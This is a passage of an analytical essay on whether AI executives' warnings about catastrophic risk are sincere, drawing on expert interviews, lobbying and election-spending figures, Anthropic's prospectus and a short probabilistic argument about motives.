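The experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other kind of influence. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and ten for influence over academic research. A company sets the agenda when it gets officials to think about some problems rather than others. One researcher complained that attention to text and image generation lets police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. Another expert said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's safety framework were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Agenda-setting is a more serious worry than Sacks's because it doesn't require anyone to lie. None of the three companies' frameworks tests for seizure of power,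 so lawmakers who start from them will tend to overlook a danger Amodei ranks above bioterrorism.

The experts also said that companies tell officials regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China, which supports the complaint that companies are deflecting rules. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

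The study can't measure how common any of this is. Its seventeen interviews record what informed outsiders believe, and some of these outsiders work for groups that compete with companies for officials' attention. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a larger group of researchers, searched news coverage of major international AI events for methods that companies use to control the public story about AI and influence policy. The researchers identified 27 patterns and compared them to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a reasonable source for what companies do in public, but they can't show whether an executive believes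 his own warning, because a sincere chief executive and a cynical one might give the same speech at the same summit.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. If AI companies behave the same way, they are more likely to seek an advantage after a law passes, when regulators have to rely on the companies' own experts to interpret it.

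### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios's *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later it spent $2.11 million in a quarter. The table combines figures from UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

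| Company | Largest quarter of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Subjects reported for that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slightly over $1 million | $3.53 million | $2.11 million | Children's online safety, export controls, data centres' electricity costs |
| OpenAI | No more than $1 million | $2.22 million | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, copyright, antitrust protection for sharing information |
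| Google | Usually over $3 million | No total reported | Usually over $3 million | Not reported; Google lobbies on much besides AI |

These sums are small for such large companies. Anthropic's lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 cost less than 0.02% of its revenue, so the spending would be worthwhile whether Amodei wanted to prevent a catastrophe or protect his profits. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also reports that companies may support or oppose the bills they list in their disclosures.

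The positions are more informative than the amounts. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic was privately asking members of Congress to vote against a federal ban on state AI laws, a central part of the Trump administration's plans. Its efforts angered White House officials. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so Anthropic's position was not unusual, but few other AI companies were willing to irritate the White House over it.

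In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly showing lawmakers its own draft bill. As Lansing describes it, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing finds the number appalling, but a lower threshold makes the law stricter, and 50 is far below the millions of deaths Amodei writes about. The word "imminent" is a bigger weakness, because a model might help a terrorist for months before anyone could call the danger imminent.

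OpenAI's private record is less consistent. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license AI models. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to weaken parts of the EU's AI law, arguing that a general model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The two positions are compatible, since Altman wanted licences only for more powerful models. But the strict rules he asked for were only a proposal, while the EU rules OpenAI tried to weaken were already being written into law.

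The election money is much larger. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposes state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that wants safety rules and chip export controls.

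Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's donation is an exception, though the side favoring regulation has less money. The donation is more than three times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Brockman gave as a private donor, so his donation is better evidence of his own views than of Altman's. Still, if the head of a company asks for oversight while its president funds opponents of state oversight, lawmakers may reasonably wonder which of them to believe.

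### What a share sale rewards

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers what could go wrong. Shareholders can sue if it leaves out an important risk, but nobody sues over a listed risk that never materialises, so a prospectus tends to list every danger in cautious language. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

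Before the filing, The State of AI, a small news site, argued that existential risk from AI had been an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic until its officers had to sign a document about it. The officers did sign the filing, which says AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But it introduces this by saying that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, which doesn't commit the company to sharing them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had been blunter in September, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance above 10% within the decade.

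A prospectus also ranks dangers by their effect on shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's filing treats a serious safety incident as a risk because it could hurt the company's business, and conflict with China as a risk because it could interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan. The filing is therefore poor evidence of how Amodei himself ranks these dangers, but it does show what investors will expect him to protect.

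They will expect growth. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Many of its costs are fixed, while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its competitors unless its AI learns to improve itself, the process that Amodei wants governments to limit. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the rules it supports could slow its growth.

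Personal wealth adds to the pressure. Amodei and his six co-founders own shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave them about $4 billion each on average. Altman told senators in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. But the company needs investors, and in October 2026 it was telling them that annual revenue might reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Google has been a public company since 2004, and its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

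So Amodei's call for a slower pace, six weeks before the filing, is hard to explain as an attempt to sell shares. A cynic could answer that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI that quarter and would have welcomed a pause. But a company that was behind would gain from a limit on everyone and lose by slowing down alone. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the others do, which fits both a cynical and a sincere motive for Amodei's call.

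### Four explanations

A leader's warnings could come to match his company's interests in at least four ways. His convictions may have shaped the business, or the business may shape what he says. He may have chosen or founded a company that suited views he already held. Or he may hold steady views and stress whichever part suits the audience. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different things.

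| Explanation | Timing | Costly acts | Private statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction shapes the business | The belief comes before the commercial interest | Sacrifices when belief and interest conflict | The same as in public |
| The business shapes the words | Warnings change soon after the company's interests change | None, unless they promise a return | Less fear and more talk of advantage |
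| People choose a company that fits their view | The belief comes before the job and stays steady | Few, because conflicts are rare; people leave when they disagree | The same as in public |
| Speakers adapt to the audience | Emphasis changes from one audience to the next | No particular prediction | The same beliefs, with different omissions |

The public evidence on timing is fairly good, and it shows that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not invent the danger to sell a product. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, while he was at Google, and Hassabis says he has worried about the risks since DeepMind began. But these early fears were mostly about loss of control, so they don't explain how each man now ranks misuse, authoritarian power and war. They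 also can't be used to separate a founder's convictions from his choice of company, because founding a company can be a way of acting on those convictions. Anthropic's founders, for example, say they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

Later changes are harder to interpret. Altman called for AI licensing in 2023 and warned against burdensome regulation in 2025. By then, OpenAI was a much bigger business with more to lose, and a US administration that disliked regulation had taken office. Either could explain his new emphasis.

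A company's willingness to sacrifice business for its leader's stated beliefs is the best test of whether commercial interests decide what that leader says. Anthropic passes this test twice, by refusing the Pentagon's terms and by banning Chinese-owned customers, but does worse on money from the Gulf states. OpenAI and Google have made fewer such sacrifices. That is weaker evidence against their leaders than it seems, because a leader whose beliefs rarely conflict with his company's interests has few occasions to sacrifice anything for them.

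Private statements would be better evidence of motive, but outsiders see only those that someone leaks or a court releases. In a September 2017 email made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The email shows that OpenAI's founders feared a seizure of power by an individual or company years before they had a product to protect. It also shows that even people who worked closely with Altman were unsure of his motives, so outsiders have little basis for claiming to know them.

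In his Gulf memo, Amodei used the same language about dictators that he uses in public, and he was franker about his compromise. That is some evidence that he means what he says, though a chief executive who writes to his entire staff must expect a leak.

The best evidence that speakers adapt comes from statements made to different audiences within a short time, like those before and after the United Nations meeting. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei also emphasized what would suit his audience. He praised the vice president, JD Vance, listed the company's agreements with the Trump administration and mentioned its Pentagon contract. He did not mention that a democratic government might turn AI on its own people, a danger he stressed three months later. In December, on a visit to repair relations with the White House, he discussed the importance of democracies winning the AI race, according to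 Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. He probably believed what he said on both occasions, but the administration did not hear the warning most relevant to it.

### Why a convenient belief can still be true

Amodei has told Fortune that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If both claims are true, that is very convenient for him. But someone who believed the second claim would naturally start a company that sold controllable models, so the match between his warnings and his business is weak evidence of insincerity.

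Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of sincere leaders and 95% of opportunists would give warnings that match their company's interests. If we began by thinking a leader equally likely to be either, the match would raise the chance that he is an opportunist only from 50% to 51%. Suppose also that 30% of sincere leaders would give up a large amount of money for their stated belief, but only 5% of opportunists would. Seeing a leader do so would raise the chance that he is sincere from 50% to 86%.

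Proving that a company was insincere would not show that its warning was false. Experiments such as the trial by Hong and colleagues test whether AI can help a beginner make a virus, and the trial's results would be the same if Anthropic made no money from the answer.

A commercial interest gives readers a reason to check a claim more carefully and to ask what the speaker leaves out. A company could believe every warning it gives and still spend less time on the dangers that would drive customers away. Amodei has suggested that AI companies publicly commit to limits on their own power, but the lobbying reports of 2026 list no bill that would make those limits law.
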